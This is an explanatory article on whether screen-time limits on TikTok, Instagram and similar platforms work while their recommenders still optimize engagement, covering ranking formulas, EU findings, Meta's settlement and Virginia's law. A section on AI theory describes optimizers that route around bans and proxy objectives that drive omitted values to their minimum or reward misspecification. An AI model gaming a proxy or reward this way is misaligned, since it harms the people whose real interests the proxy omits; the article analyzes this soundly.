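# Do Usage Limits Work on Platforms That Still Optimize for Engagement?

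## How engagement ranking and usage limits work

A usage limit is a rule about how long or when a person may use an app or game. Over the past fifteen years, governments have imposed such limits on young users, and game, social media and chatbot companies have added their own, such as screen-time caps, break reminders and night blocks. Most of these products kept an engagement objective, the goal of raising measured use such as time spent, clicks, comments or return visits. An add-on limit is one that leaves this objective unchanged. Whether add-on limits can do much is disputed.

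In March 2023, the short-video app TikTok announced one of the best-known usage limits, a default of 60 minutes a day for every account held by someone under 18. CNN (2023) reported that teenagers would be able to switch the default off, and that anyone who reached the limit would have to enter a passcode to continue. For example, when a fifteen-year-old reaches the limit on a school night, the video stops and a passcode prompt appears, but the next video plays as soon as she enters the code.

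The limit in this scene is just a timer, a threshold and a passcode box on top of the rest of the app. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) raises concerns about the app's endless feed, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. Some of these features have limits of their own (TikTok says teenagers get no notifications after bedtime). But the recommender has already selected what the fifteen-year-old will see at minute 61, using the same method as at minute 5.

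### How the feed picks the next video

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a user from a very large pool. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees and leaked documents. Filters first remove banned material. A quick, rough model then cuts the remaining items to about 500, a slower model scores each of them, and a final step reorders them to keep the feed varied. X, formerly Twitter, uses the same design. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the company's released code, the main feed gathers about 1,700 posts for scoring when a user opens it.

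The machine-learning system that does the scoring, and so decides what the user sees next, is the ranking model. Its usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢ·pᵢ

Each pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, such as liking, replying to or reporting it. Each weight wᵢ is the value the company puts on that action. The feed shows the items with the highest scores first.

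Much less is known about TikTok's formula than about X's. X published its working weights in August 2026. They include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Suppose an app with these weights can show the fifteen-year-old either video A, a guitar lesson, or video B, a quarrel between two streamers. The probabilities below are invented.

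| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: product | B: probability | B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.128** | | **0.227** |

The quarrel plays first, although she is more than twice as likely to like the guitar lesson. The huge penalty for a report barely matters here, because it multiplies a tiny probability. (When X released the weights, people worked out that one report cancels 468 likes; the company then added a note to the code explaining that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer and not to counts.)

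The same score can include predicted viewing time. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog analysis of the X code, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. If the model predicts 15 seconds on the guitar lesson and 40 on the quarrel, their scores rise to 0.188 and 0.387, and the gap between them doubles. Video platforms rely more on viewing time than X does. YouTube has ranked by expected watch time since 2012, according to an essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time.

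Platforms score these small actions because they can be measured immediately. Every video yields a record of what the user did with it, whereas, according to the essay, nobody has a good way to connect one choice of video to revenue or to whether the user is still there next year. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that platforms optimize in place of what they really want. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no platform optimizes for engagement alone, and that platforms also add penalties for things like low-quality news.

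The Knight essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves data on more than half a million of them. The 60-minute default allows that same hour a day, so even a teenager who always obeyed the prompt would give the ranking model plenty of training data.

### Two optimizers

An optimizer here is anything that picks the option that scores best on some measure. An engagement platform contains two optimizers, and people arguing about usage limits often treat them as one.

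The ranking model picks videos using the sum above, which has no term for minutes used today or minutes left before the 60-minute limit, and no penalty for a video that takes the user past it. Published designs usually leave such terms out. A company could add one, and outsiders might not find out, since the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited came without its weights, thresholds and experiment settings. A limit may also affect the ranking model indirectly, because the model learns from past behaviour. If a hard limit makes everyone leave at minute 60, the training data will contain little viewing past that point. But the model cannot move or shrink the prompt or change its wording.

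The company chooses nearly everything else, including the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the predicted probabilities as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. X's weight for a reply fell from 13.5 in the 2023 release to 5.0 in the figures of August 2026. In the example of the two videos, raising the weight of a like from 0.5 to 2.5 would put the guitar lesson first, with a score of 0.328 against 0.307, without changing any prediction about the teenager.

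Other measurements largely guide these choices. Companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these figures indicate how much attention they can sell to advertisers, as a second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. Thorburn and colleagues cite Google and LinkedIn as having used algorithms to choose weights that serve one overriding metric, such as retention. Managers' targets also favor repeat use, if the plaintiffs suing Meta and other platforms are right. *We're basically pushers* (The Markup, 2026) reports that their filings quote a Meta researcher who allegedly wrote that directives from the top were about "making sure people keep coming back for more". Meta did not immediately respond to The Markup's request for comment. In court, the companies have argued that the First Amendment protects such choices as editorial decisions.

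The company's main tool is the launch test, a randomized trial of a product change. Engineers randomly assign some users to the old version or a new one, wait a few days or weeks, and compare the groups on a list of metrics. If the new version does well enough, everybody gets it. The X code has a switch for this general type of experiment. According to JOPR, it can sort every pairing of a post and a viewer into one of a hundred stable groups, so that engineers can withhold a chosen share of the pairings, though the default share is zero.

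Launch tests affect usage limits as well as feeds. In a hypothetical example, a company tests two break prompts. One fills the screen and requires a passcode, and it cuts daily use by 6%. The other is a banner that fades after three seconds, and it cuts daily use by 0.5%. If the company has a rule that no launch may reduce time spent by more than 1%, it launches the banner. Nobody set out to build a weak limit, but the rule led the company to choose one and would do so again at the next redesign.

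The ranking model and the company threaten a limit in different ways. A limit that locks the user out would be fairly safe from the ranking model alone, because the model would fill the permitted hour with the most engaging videos it could find, and then the hour would end. It matters much more whether the company controls the limit. If it writes the prompt, sets the default and measures the result, it can weaken all three, intentionally or not. If it must obey someone else's limit, it cannot do that, but it can still test whatever the rule leaves open, such as how strictly to check a user's age or which notification to send when the block ends. Social media companies are well equipped for this work. They employ hundreds of psychologists, and the Knight essay on recommendation algorithms notes that their expertise goes into interfaces, while the ranking model only looks for patterns in behaviour.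 Break prompts are part of the interface, so companies can apply that expertise to them.

### Kinds of limit

Limits therefore need sorting by who designs them, who can lift them and what they count.

| Kind | Who designs it | Who can lift it | What it usually counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The company | No one needs to; use continues | Minutes in a session or a day | A message that suggests a break |
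| Overridable cap | The company, or the maker of a separate app | The user | Minutes a day on one account or device | TikTok's 60 minutes for a fifteen-year-old |
| Parent-locked cap | The company builds it, a parent sets it | The parent | Minutes a day, or hours of the clock | TikTok's Time Away |
| Statutory cap | A legislature or regulator; the company builds it | No one, or only those the law names | Minutes, permitted hours, or age | China's playtime rules |

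Reminders and overridable caps are both overridable limits, meaning the user can dismiss them, switch them off or extend them alone. A hard limit locks the user out, and the user cannot lift it alone. Either kind can be set to any number of minutes. *TikTok is installing a 1-hour time limit for children and teens* (Chapman, 2023) reports that a fifteen-year-old could override TikTok's 60-minute default from the start, while children under 13 had the same limit and prompt but needed a parent to set or enter the passcode.

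Parent-locked caps apply only if a parent turns them on. The European Commission said TikTok's parental controls may not be effective because they require extra time and skill from parents.

People can shift their use to whatever a limit doesn't count. A cap on one account's minutes doesn't apply to a second account, and using a second account or a false age to get past a limit is called circumvention. A cap on one app doesn't apply to other apps, and moving to something the limit doesn't cover is called displacement. A night block restricts use only during set hours, so someone can still spend six hours on the app in the afternoon. Australia's minimum age for social media depends only on the user's age, which makes it a cap of zero for everyone younger. Some limits are not designed by a company or a legislature alone. Meta's two-hour cap for teenagers, for example, came out of a negotiation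 with US states.

### What it means for a limit to survive

People who say that a limit "works", or that it cannot survive on an engagement-driven platform, may mean any of three things.

People who say a usage limit works may mean that it stays in force. The company has not removed it, weakened it or made it hard to find, and the law behind it is still in effect. This is the easiest claim to check. TikTok still describes the 60-minute limit as an automatic setting for every teenager, but that would be true even if every teenager entered the passcode to keep watching every night.

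People who say a usage limit works may mean that it reduces use. Testing this requires comparing use under the limit with use by similar people who have no limit, or with the same people's use before it. It also requires deciding which use to count, because a cap can lower time on one app without changing total screen time.

People who say a usage limit works may also mean that it achieves its purpose, such as better sleep, less compulsive use or better mental health. Reduced use does not guarantee this. A teenager who gives up twenty minutes of videos on the bus but still watches for an hour at midnight has cut her use and sleeps no better. If a night block instead moves that hour to five in the afternoon, her total use is unchanged, but she can get to bed earlier. The European Commission's case against TikTok involves both meanings. The Commission complains that the time tools are "easy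 to dismiss", which concerns whether they reduce use. It also complains that TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it, which concerns compulsive use, something a daily total of minutes measures poorly.

### The main cases

- **November 2011.** South Korea bars children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m.
- **November 2019 and August 2021.** China caps minors' time in online games, then replaces the cap with a few permitted hours a week.
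- **March 2023.** TikTok announces its 60-minute default for users under 18.
- **March 2025.** TikTok (2025) adds Time Away, with which parents block the app at times they choose. Teenagers can ask for more time, and the parents decide.
- **December 2025.** Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts takes effect.
- **February 2026.** The European Commission finds, on a preliminary basis, that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It calls for changes to the recommender system as well as effective screen-time breaks.
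- **2026.** Meta settles with almost all of the US states' attorneys general and agrees to what DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe as a suite of new features and settings for teenagers. The two-hour cap is among them.

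## The view that limits fail unless the objective changes

Many regulators, researchers and campaigners believe that usage limits can achieve little unless the platform optimizes for something other than engagement. In the strongest version of this view, a company that profits from longer use will build limits that barely reduce it, even if everyone involved means well.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

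The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, came close to this view in its preliminary finding of February 2026. It argued that TikTok keeps "rewarding" users with new videos, which shifts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may reduce their self-control. If so, a prompt that anyone can dismiss relies on the self-control that the feed has weakened. The Commission found that TikTok's time tools add only "limited friction" and concluded that TikTok needs to "change the basic design of its service", for example by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and changing its recommender system.

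Screen-time breaks are a limit, so the Commission sees some use for limits. It thinks TikTok's present ones do too little and that better ones should come with a new design. The February announcement left open what the recommender system should aim for instead.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the evidence. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data, but Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) noted in March that the findings were still unpublished. The figures that did come out concern use. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that no platform gets more use after midnight from those aged 13 to 18. The default one-hour limit does not keep the heaviest users to an hour, but these figures don't show how long they would watch without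 it.

That comparison matters because the law requires measures against such risks to be effective. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that in TikTok's own risk report, the company measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by what the tools achieve.

TikTok called the February finding a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to fight it by every available means. Desmarais, in *TikTok's 'addictive' design breaches EU law, European Commission says*, reports that TikTok defended its tools by saying that experts agree on no single approach to screen time, so it offers many and lets people decide. The company also mentioned sleep hours and badges for users who stick to their limits. This is a reasonable case for choice, but it does not answer the charge that the tools have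 little effect.

In July 2026 the Commission reached a parallel preliminary finding against Meta over Instagram and Facebook, and this time it named the objective, calling for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* said this went further than the TikTok finding and directly challenged the key purpose of such a system. Meta rejected the finding, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called its legal basis contestable.

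TikTok received a further preliminary finding on 6 November, about feeds that lead users from one sad video to a long run of them. It called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate". All of these findings were still preliminary in mid-November. They could lead to fines of up to 6% of global turnover, but a researcher interviewed in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed to an earlier case that had taken a year or more.

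In 2024 the Commission made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw the TikTok Lite Rewards programme permanently from the EU (EU Reporter, 2024). The programme gave users points for activities such as watching videos. Withdrawing it removed one means of raising engagement but left the ranking model unchanged.

### The critics of Meta's settlement

Meta's settlement with US states in August 2026 drew similar objections. (Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.) Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote Jennifer King, a Stanford privacy researcher, who said the settlement does not address infinite scroll and that Instagram and Facebook are "optimized for maximum engagement and profitability". Meetali Jain, director of the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, criticised "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving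 the platforms".

A day later Jain joined a panel, transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, where Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, said that the settlement shortens teenagers' exposure to the feed but that "when you get there, you're going to be exposed to it all". Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, compared the daily cap to an allowance of "two hours of alcohol or two hours of cigarettes a day", according to Shahid (2026), *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*. The comparison is a good argument that two hours can still do harm, but it doesn't show that the limit achieves nothing, because somebody who goes from five hours of drinking to two is better off.

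Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users than by learning what they like, since people with more predictable tastes are easier to serve. A time cap would leave that incentive in place. Russell's argument assumes an algorithm that plans over many interactions. A model that only scores each video by the viewer's likely reaction does not plan ahead, although retraining it on behaviour it has helped to shape could still push users toward more predictable tastes.

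The critics do not agree on a replacement. Shahid wants a feed divided into pages and no targeted advertising to minors, which would remove features and revenue but need not change the ranking. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, wants feeds built on users' stated preferences. Cooper's institute has drafted a model bill that would require companies to optimize for users' long-term interests. Cooper has doubts about the chronological feed that Meta must offer, because it has drawbacks and very few people change a default. Facebook found with its 2018 ranking change that swapping one measure of engagement for another does not solve the problem either. In the United States, a new objective may also be harder to impose than a limit. Jain herself said the states had obtained more than their legislatures could have, given how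 often companies challenge such laws under the First Amendment.

### The argument in four steps

The critics seldom set out their reasoning in full, but it comes to this:

1. A company that can choose among several designs for a limit chooses the one that costs it least engagement.
2. A limit restricts only what it counts, so use moves to whatever it leaves out.
3. The company gets more engagement out of the time that remains.
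4. The limit therefore achieves much less than its number of minutes suggests.

### Why a company would choose a weak limit

Constrained optimization, the mathematics of doing as well as possible under a restriction, gives the pressure on a limit a precise meaning. Let x stand for everything the company can choose, including the ranking weights, the notifications and the break prompt. E(x) is the engagement that results, and c(x) is whatever the limit counts, say minutes a day. With a limit of b minutes, the company's problem is to

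maximize E(x) subject to c(x) ≤ b.

Call the best achievable result E\*(b). The standard method combines the objective and the limit in one expression, with a multiplier λ that charges the company for every minute:

L(x, λ) = E(x) − λ·(c(x) − b)

At the best choice of x, one more minute would bring in exactly as much engagement as it costs, so a minute is worth λ. Loosening the limit by one minute lets the company collect that amount. Hence

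λ = dE\*/db.

The shadow price, λ, is the extra engagement the company would gain if the limit were one unit looser. If the limit is not binding, λ is zero.

Suppose that m minutes of use are worth 100m − m²/2 points of engagement to a company. Each minute is worth a little less than the one before, and the total peaks at 100 minutes. A limit of b minutes, where b is below 100, then has a shadow price of 100 − b points a minute. The shadow price is 10 for a 90-minute limit and 40 for a 60-minute limit, but zero for a 120-minute limit because nobody reaches it. The company would therefore gain most from loosening the limits that would change behaviour most.

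If the company instead scored m minutes as 60m − m²/2, which peaks at 60, the shadow price of a 60-minute limit would fall to zero. The company would choose 60 minutes anyway and would gain nothing by weakening the limit. The best argument for changing the objective is that it removes the incentive to weaken the limit, whereas tightening the limit increases that incentive.

A company that writes its own prompt can act on this pressure in a launch test. The earlier example had two prompts and a rule against large losses. With a third prompt, how the company ranks the versions that pass also matters. Suppose teenagers use an app for 100 minutes a day, including 40 minutes after the break prompt appears, and engineers test three versions of the prompt.

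| Prompt | Share of the 40 minutes it prevents | Minutes lost | Minutes left | Loses more than 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner that fades | 5% | 2 | 98 | No |
| Full-screen message with a "continue" button | 20% | 8 | 92 | No |
| Full-screen message with a long wait | 60% | 24 | 76 | Yes |

The company has a general rule that no launch may cut use by more than 10%, which rules out the long wait. The engineers rank the other two options by engagement, as they would any two versions of a feature, and the banner ranks first, again without anyone intending a weak limit.

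If they had kept the 10% rule but ranked the prompts by minutes saved, they would have launched the "continue" button, which had four times the effect. Without the rule, they would have launched the long wait, which had twelve times the effect. Neither option requires changing the feed's ranking model, so for this step of the argument, the objective that needs changing is the one the company uses to judge launches.

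TikTok reportedly found that its own time-limit tool reduced use by only about 1.5 minutes a day, which resembles the outcome in the example. But a small effect shows only that the company released a weak limit. Direct evidence that companies choose limits this way would also include the results for the versions they rejected, or the rule they used to reject them. A company may also release a weak limit because it believes, as TikTok says it does, that users should decide for themselves, or because it fears that a harsh prompt will send them to a rival.

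### What happens to the rest of the time

Almost by definition, a limit restricts only what it counts. Cooper noted that the Meta settlement leaves out chatbots, even Meta's own, so a user can leave Instagram and spend the rest of the evening with one of them. It is uncertain how much use moves elsewhere. In an open letter, Meta told TikTok and YouTube that the new protections would be "truly effective" only if those companies adopted them too. Cooper took this as an admission that young users feel driven to open another app as soon as they put one down. But Meta might have written the same thing if it wanted its competitors to bear the same costs, so the letter is weak evidence of how much use moves.

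The Commission's November finding is a better example, although it concerns a content rule. TikTok removes videos that break its policies on suicide and self-harm. According to the Commission, the feed can still harm a vulnerable user by showing them one permitted video about sadness after another. TikTok spaces out similar videos to prevent this, but Isola found that TikTok does not say in its report how much repetition it tolerates. The report supports its risk rating partly with counts of removed videos, which do not cover the permitted ones.

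The claim that companies get more out of the remaining time has the least evidence behind it. Cooper complains that the feed stays the same during the permitted hours, not that it gets worse. Shahid objects that the settlement doesn't restrict data collection or targeted advertising in those hours, so Meta would be free to intensify them. Neither provides measurements from before and after a cap.

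There is a plausible mechanism, however. Suppose a teenager would watch 150 minutes a day without advertisements, and each advertisement per ten minutes of video cuts her daily viewing by 25 minutes. The company then has to weigh showing more advertisements against keeping her watching longer.

| Situation | Ads per ten minutes | Minutes watched | Ads seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
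| 60-minute cap, nothing else changes | 3 | 60 | 18 |
| 60-minute cap, company adjusts | 3.6 | 60 | 21.6 |

Without a cap, the company does best by showing three advertisements per ten minutes. With a 60-minute cap, it loses minutes 61 to 75 however few advertisements it shows, so it can show them more often, up to the point where she would choose to stop at 60 minutes anyway. Her viewing falls by 20%, but the number of advertisements she sees falls by only 4%. A firm cap can also help her, because features that only prolong a session, such as late-evening autoplay, lose their value to the company once the cap ends the session. Researchers would have to measure which effect is larger.

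It is therefore plausible that limits achieve less than promised, but concluding that they fail requires more evidence. If a firm cap removes 40 minutes a day, and 15 of those go to other apps and 5 to a second account, the teenager still gets 20 minutes back. The cap would have no net effect only if displacement and circumvention absorbed all 40 minutes. If an overridable prompt prevents only 2 minutes of use, they would need to absorb only those 2 minutes to cancel its effect.

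### The same argument in AI theory

AI alignment researchers have a general version of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people in the field, calls it the "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid the action that best serves a system's goal, the system will tend to choose the most similar action that is still allowed. For example, a system that maximizes reported happiness and is forbidden to give people one drug may give them another with much the same effect.

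The argument assumes that the goal still favours the forbidden result, that the system has many options to search, and that the ban describes particular actions rather than what is wrong with them. It fits the company better than the feed, because a ranking model can recommend a permitted video that resembles a banned one, but only the company can redesign a prompt.

Russell has argued more generally that a system optimizing a goal that depends on only some of the relevant variables will often push the others to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Whenever an attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum, the machine can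 lower it a little and spend the freed resources on one inside the proxy. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

The minimum might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimizing the proxy then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps optimizing until it has as much of the proxy as it can get.

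Their example is a recommender system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table uses their formulas with an invented starting point, and adds two limits that hold omitted attributes fixed.

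| What the system does | Revenue plus engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.0 | 6 | 6 | 18.0 |
| Maximizes the proxy | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Maximizes the proxy, well-being held at 6 | 11.3 | 0 | 6 | 17.3 |
| Maximizes the proxy, diversity and well-being held at 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Maximizes all four | 10.0 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

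Maximizing the proxy more than doubles the measured score but leaves the designer worse off than at the start. The loss stops at 14.1 because, with this formula, pushing diversity or well-being below zero frees no more resources. A limit that protects only well-being prevents most of the loss, but diversity still collapses and the total still ends below its starting value. A limit that protects both attributes gives nearly as good a result as the perfect objective, even though the system still maximizes the proxy.

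Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the last point in general. If the machine must leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy values the included ones correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. So the paper whose theorem people might cite against add-on limits also proves that a complete set of them would work. A complete set is difficult to achieve because, as they acknowledge, the omitted attributes are numerous and partly unknown. A cap on minutes only restricts how long the feed can act on these attributes, without holding any of them fixed.

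Changing the objective can go wrong too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a reward function that gives a lot of credit for the right goal but also a little for a step on the way to it. In its main example, the system gets a large reward M once for reaching the goal and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state, while staying at the intermediate step earns an average of M/20 per turn. If M is 100, and reaching the goal and the time afterward take 100 turns in total with no other reward, pursuing the goal earns an average of 1 point per turn and staying put earns 5, so the system never pursues the goal. The example is artificial, but a platform that added user satisfaction to its ranking formula and kept a small reward for watch time could make the same mistake.

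For this reason, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people correct the proxy at regular intervals. They can guarantee steady improvement only under further conditions, including that the machine does not change the world too quickly for people to react. Platforms can finish a launch test in days or weeks, while the Commission, which opened its TikTok investigation in 2024, was still waiting in November 2026 for the company's formal response to its latest findings.

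## The view that firm limits work whatever the platform optimizes

People who favour firm limits accept much of what the critics say about companies that profit from longer use, but they conclude that someone other than the companies should control the limit. The state attorneys general who settled with Meta take this view, as do legislators who want caps written into law. Meta has also argued for firm limits since August 2026.

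The day before the settlement, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, on the witness stand about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public although very few teenagers used it (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). Meta denied the states' allegations. The states wanted a limit that teenagers could not ignore, though a critic of limits could cite the same feature as proof that limits fail.

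### A lock holds under any objective

According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement's daily limit and night block are defaults that "can only be lifted by a parent", so they are hard limits unless a parent intervenes.

In the notation used for the shadow price, a working lock guarantees that c(x) ≤ b for any value of E(x). With a 120-minute limit, the app closes after minute 120 no matter how much the company values minute 121. A stronger motive to loosen the lock increases usage only if the company can act on it.

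The claim that firm limits work whatever the platform optimizes is close to true by definition, so it settles less of the dispute than it seems to. The critics doubt that a company optimizing for engagement will build a good limit and keep it working.

### Who sets, measures and lifts the limit

Supporters answer that the company should not make those decisions alone. Their main example in US law is Virginia's Senate Bill 854, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2025. By default, it limits every user under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform, and a parent can raise or lower that limit. The table compares it with TikTok's default and Meta's settlement.

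| | TikTok's 60-minute default | Virginia's SB 854 | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | TikTok | The legislature | Meta and the states |
| Who checks compliance | TikTok | The state attorney general | An independent auditor |
| Who can lift the limit | The teenager | A parent | A parent |
| If the company drops the limit | It has changed its own policy | $7,500 per violation, after 30 days to comply | The states can go to court |

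According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor can see Meta's systems, records and nonprivileged data, can question its staff, and reports to a committee of attorneys general. This makes it harder for Meta to weaken the limit through a series of launch tests that nobody outside the company sees. But Meta still builds the lock and designs the screen on which a parent decides whether to lift it.

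The Virginia Attorney General's *Opening Brief of Appellant* (2026) argues that a one-hour default gives platforms a reason to make parental controls easy to find. Suppose a company optimizes its app for engagement, and a child would use the app for 100 minutes a day without a limit. If there is no default limit, the company loses 40 minutes of daily use for each parent who finds the controls and sets a one-hour cap, so it does best by burying the controls in a menu. If the default is one hour, the company gains 40 minutes for each parent who finds the controls and removes the cap, so it does best by making them prominent.

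This is the cleverest idea on this side of the debate because it uses the engagement objective instead of working against it. But a company that wants parents to find the setting also wants them to remove the cap, and it can run launch tests on the message it uses to ask them. The clause of SB 854 that sets the hour doesn't restrict how a platform may ask.

### Minutes are easier to check than a good objective

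The duty to limit use is a single sentence in SB 854. An inspector could test compliance by opening an account for an invented fifteen-year-old and timing its use. It would be much harder to check whether Meta had built a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system, as the European Commission wants, because the inspector would need the ranking weights, the launch-test records and an agreed objective for the system. The people who want a new objective have not agreed on one.

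Even so, someone has to decide which minutes count. Meta combines time on Facebook and Instagram, including time on any second account it detects, but excludes direct messages. Virginia counts each platform separately. According to the state's brief, teenagers average nearly five hours a day across various platforms. A fifteen-year-old who spread five hours evenly over five apps could comply with SB 854 without reducing their total use.

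The state's choice of which services to cover also caused it more legal trouble than the one-hour limit did. SB 854 exempts interactive gaming and services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment, e-commerce or other material the provider has selected. These exemptions became one of the main grounds for blocking the law.

### A cap on every rival

Competition may also stop a company from adopting a cap it would otherwise accept. In an invented example, companies A and B each earn 10 from teenagers' use and lose 4 of it to lawsuits and angry parents. A cap would reduce a company's earnings to 8 and its losses to 1. If only one company has a cap, teenagers move use worth another 3 to its rival. Each cell of the table gives company A's result first.

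| | B adopts a cap | B has no cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts a cap** | 7, 7 | 4, 9 |
| **A has no cap** | 9, 4 | 6, 6 |

Both companies would do better with a common cap (7 each) than with no caps (6 each). But each does better without a cap whatever the other does. It gets 9 instead of 7 if its rival has a cap, and 6 instead of 4 if its rival doesn't. So neither adopts one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which separate choices leave everyone worse off than an agreement would. A law requiring both companies to have a cap would give them 7 each, as would a penalty of more than 2 on any company without one.

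The result depends on two of the assumptions. If the use that teenagers moved were worth only 0.5 instead of 3, each company would do better with a cap even if it acted alone, so the companies wouldn't need to coordinate. If lawsuits and angry parents cost the companies nothing, both would prefer no caps at all and would adopt a common cap only if forced to.

### Meta's appeal to TikTok and YouTube

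Meta made the competition argument publicly on the day it settled. It wrote in its *Open letter to TikTok and YouTube to join us in supporting teens* (2026) that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," but gave no figures for how many do. Some of the attorneys general also wanted change beyond Meta. In *AG Nessel Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta* (2026), Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel hoped for "a turning point for the entire social media industry".

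The settlement gives the states a financial incentive to seek limits on Meta's competitors. Meta (2026) said it will pay the states the last 30% of the total, about $5.3 billion, only if TikTok and YouTube adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay a matching amount. Meta's own limits would then become stricter and last ten years instead of five. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, called this a "bounty" for imposing rules on competitors and reported finding no precedent for it.

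The payoff table helps explain why Meta might want a bounty. If company A could credibly promise to adopt a cap only if B did, B would get 7 by joining and 6 by refusing, so it would join. But only the stricter terms of Meta's cap depend on what its rivals do. The two-hour limit runs for five years regardless, so TikTok could hope to pick up teenagers who had used up their time on Instagram. The $5.3 billion gives the states a reason to press TikTok and YouTube, and that pressure supplies the missing penalty for refusing a cap.

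Meta has a commercial interest in a common cap, which would stop its rivals from gaining the teenagers it locks out. The stricter limit is also one hour per app, so a teenager could still spend two hours a day on Meta's two apps but only one on TikTok. If the rivals refuse, Meta keeps the $5.3 billion and can say that it went first. Meta repeated the appeal in full-page newspaper advertisements, which CTech called a "spin campaign". One criticism listed in AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a company has used a lawsuit against itself to shape the rules for its whole industry.

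None of this makes the argument wrong. Spangler (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* that researchers were still saying in late November that the deal needs the other platforms.

In September, TikTok moved partway toward Meta's standard by accepting a two-hour limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. for teenagers in Alabama. Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, reported that TikTok accepted these terms just before a trial and had not publicly answered Meta's open letter. The threat of a verdict is a likelier cause than the letter. TikTok also copied Meta's bounty by agreeing to pay Alabama up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach qualifying settlements with the company. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" next to Meta's, so the states now have a financial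 incentive to spread TikTok's weaker standard as well as Meta's.

### Age checks and parents who lift the cap

A lock for teenagers works only on accounts that the company knows belong to teenagers. Some children under 13 get onto Meta's apps with false birth dates, as Ruwitch noted, and older children can do the same to avoid a cap. SB 854 would accept a "neutral age screen", typically a form that asks for a date of birth without hinting at which answer gets the user in. Meta has promised better technology for spotting teenagers who claim to be adults. It also wants app stores to verify ages, which would shift much of the work to Apple and Google. With stricter checks, adults may have to prove their age too.

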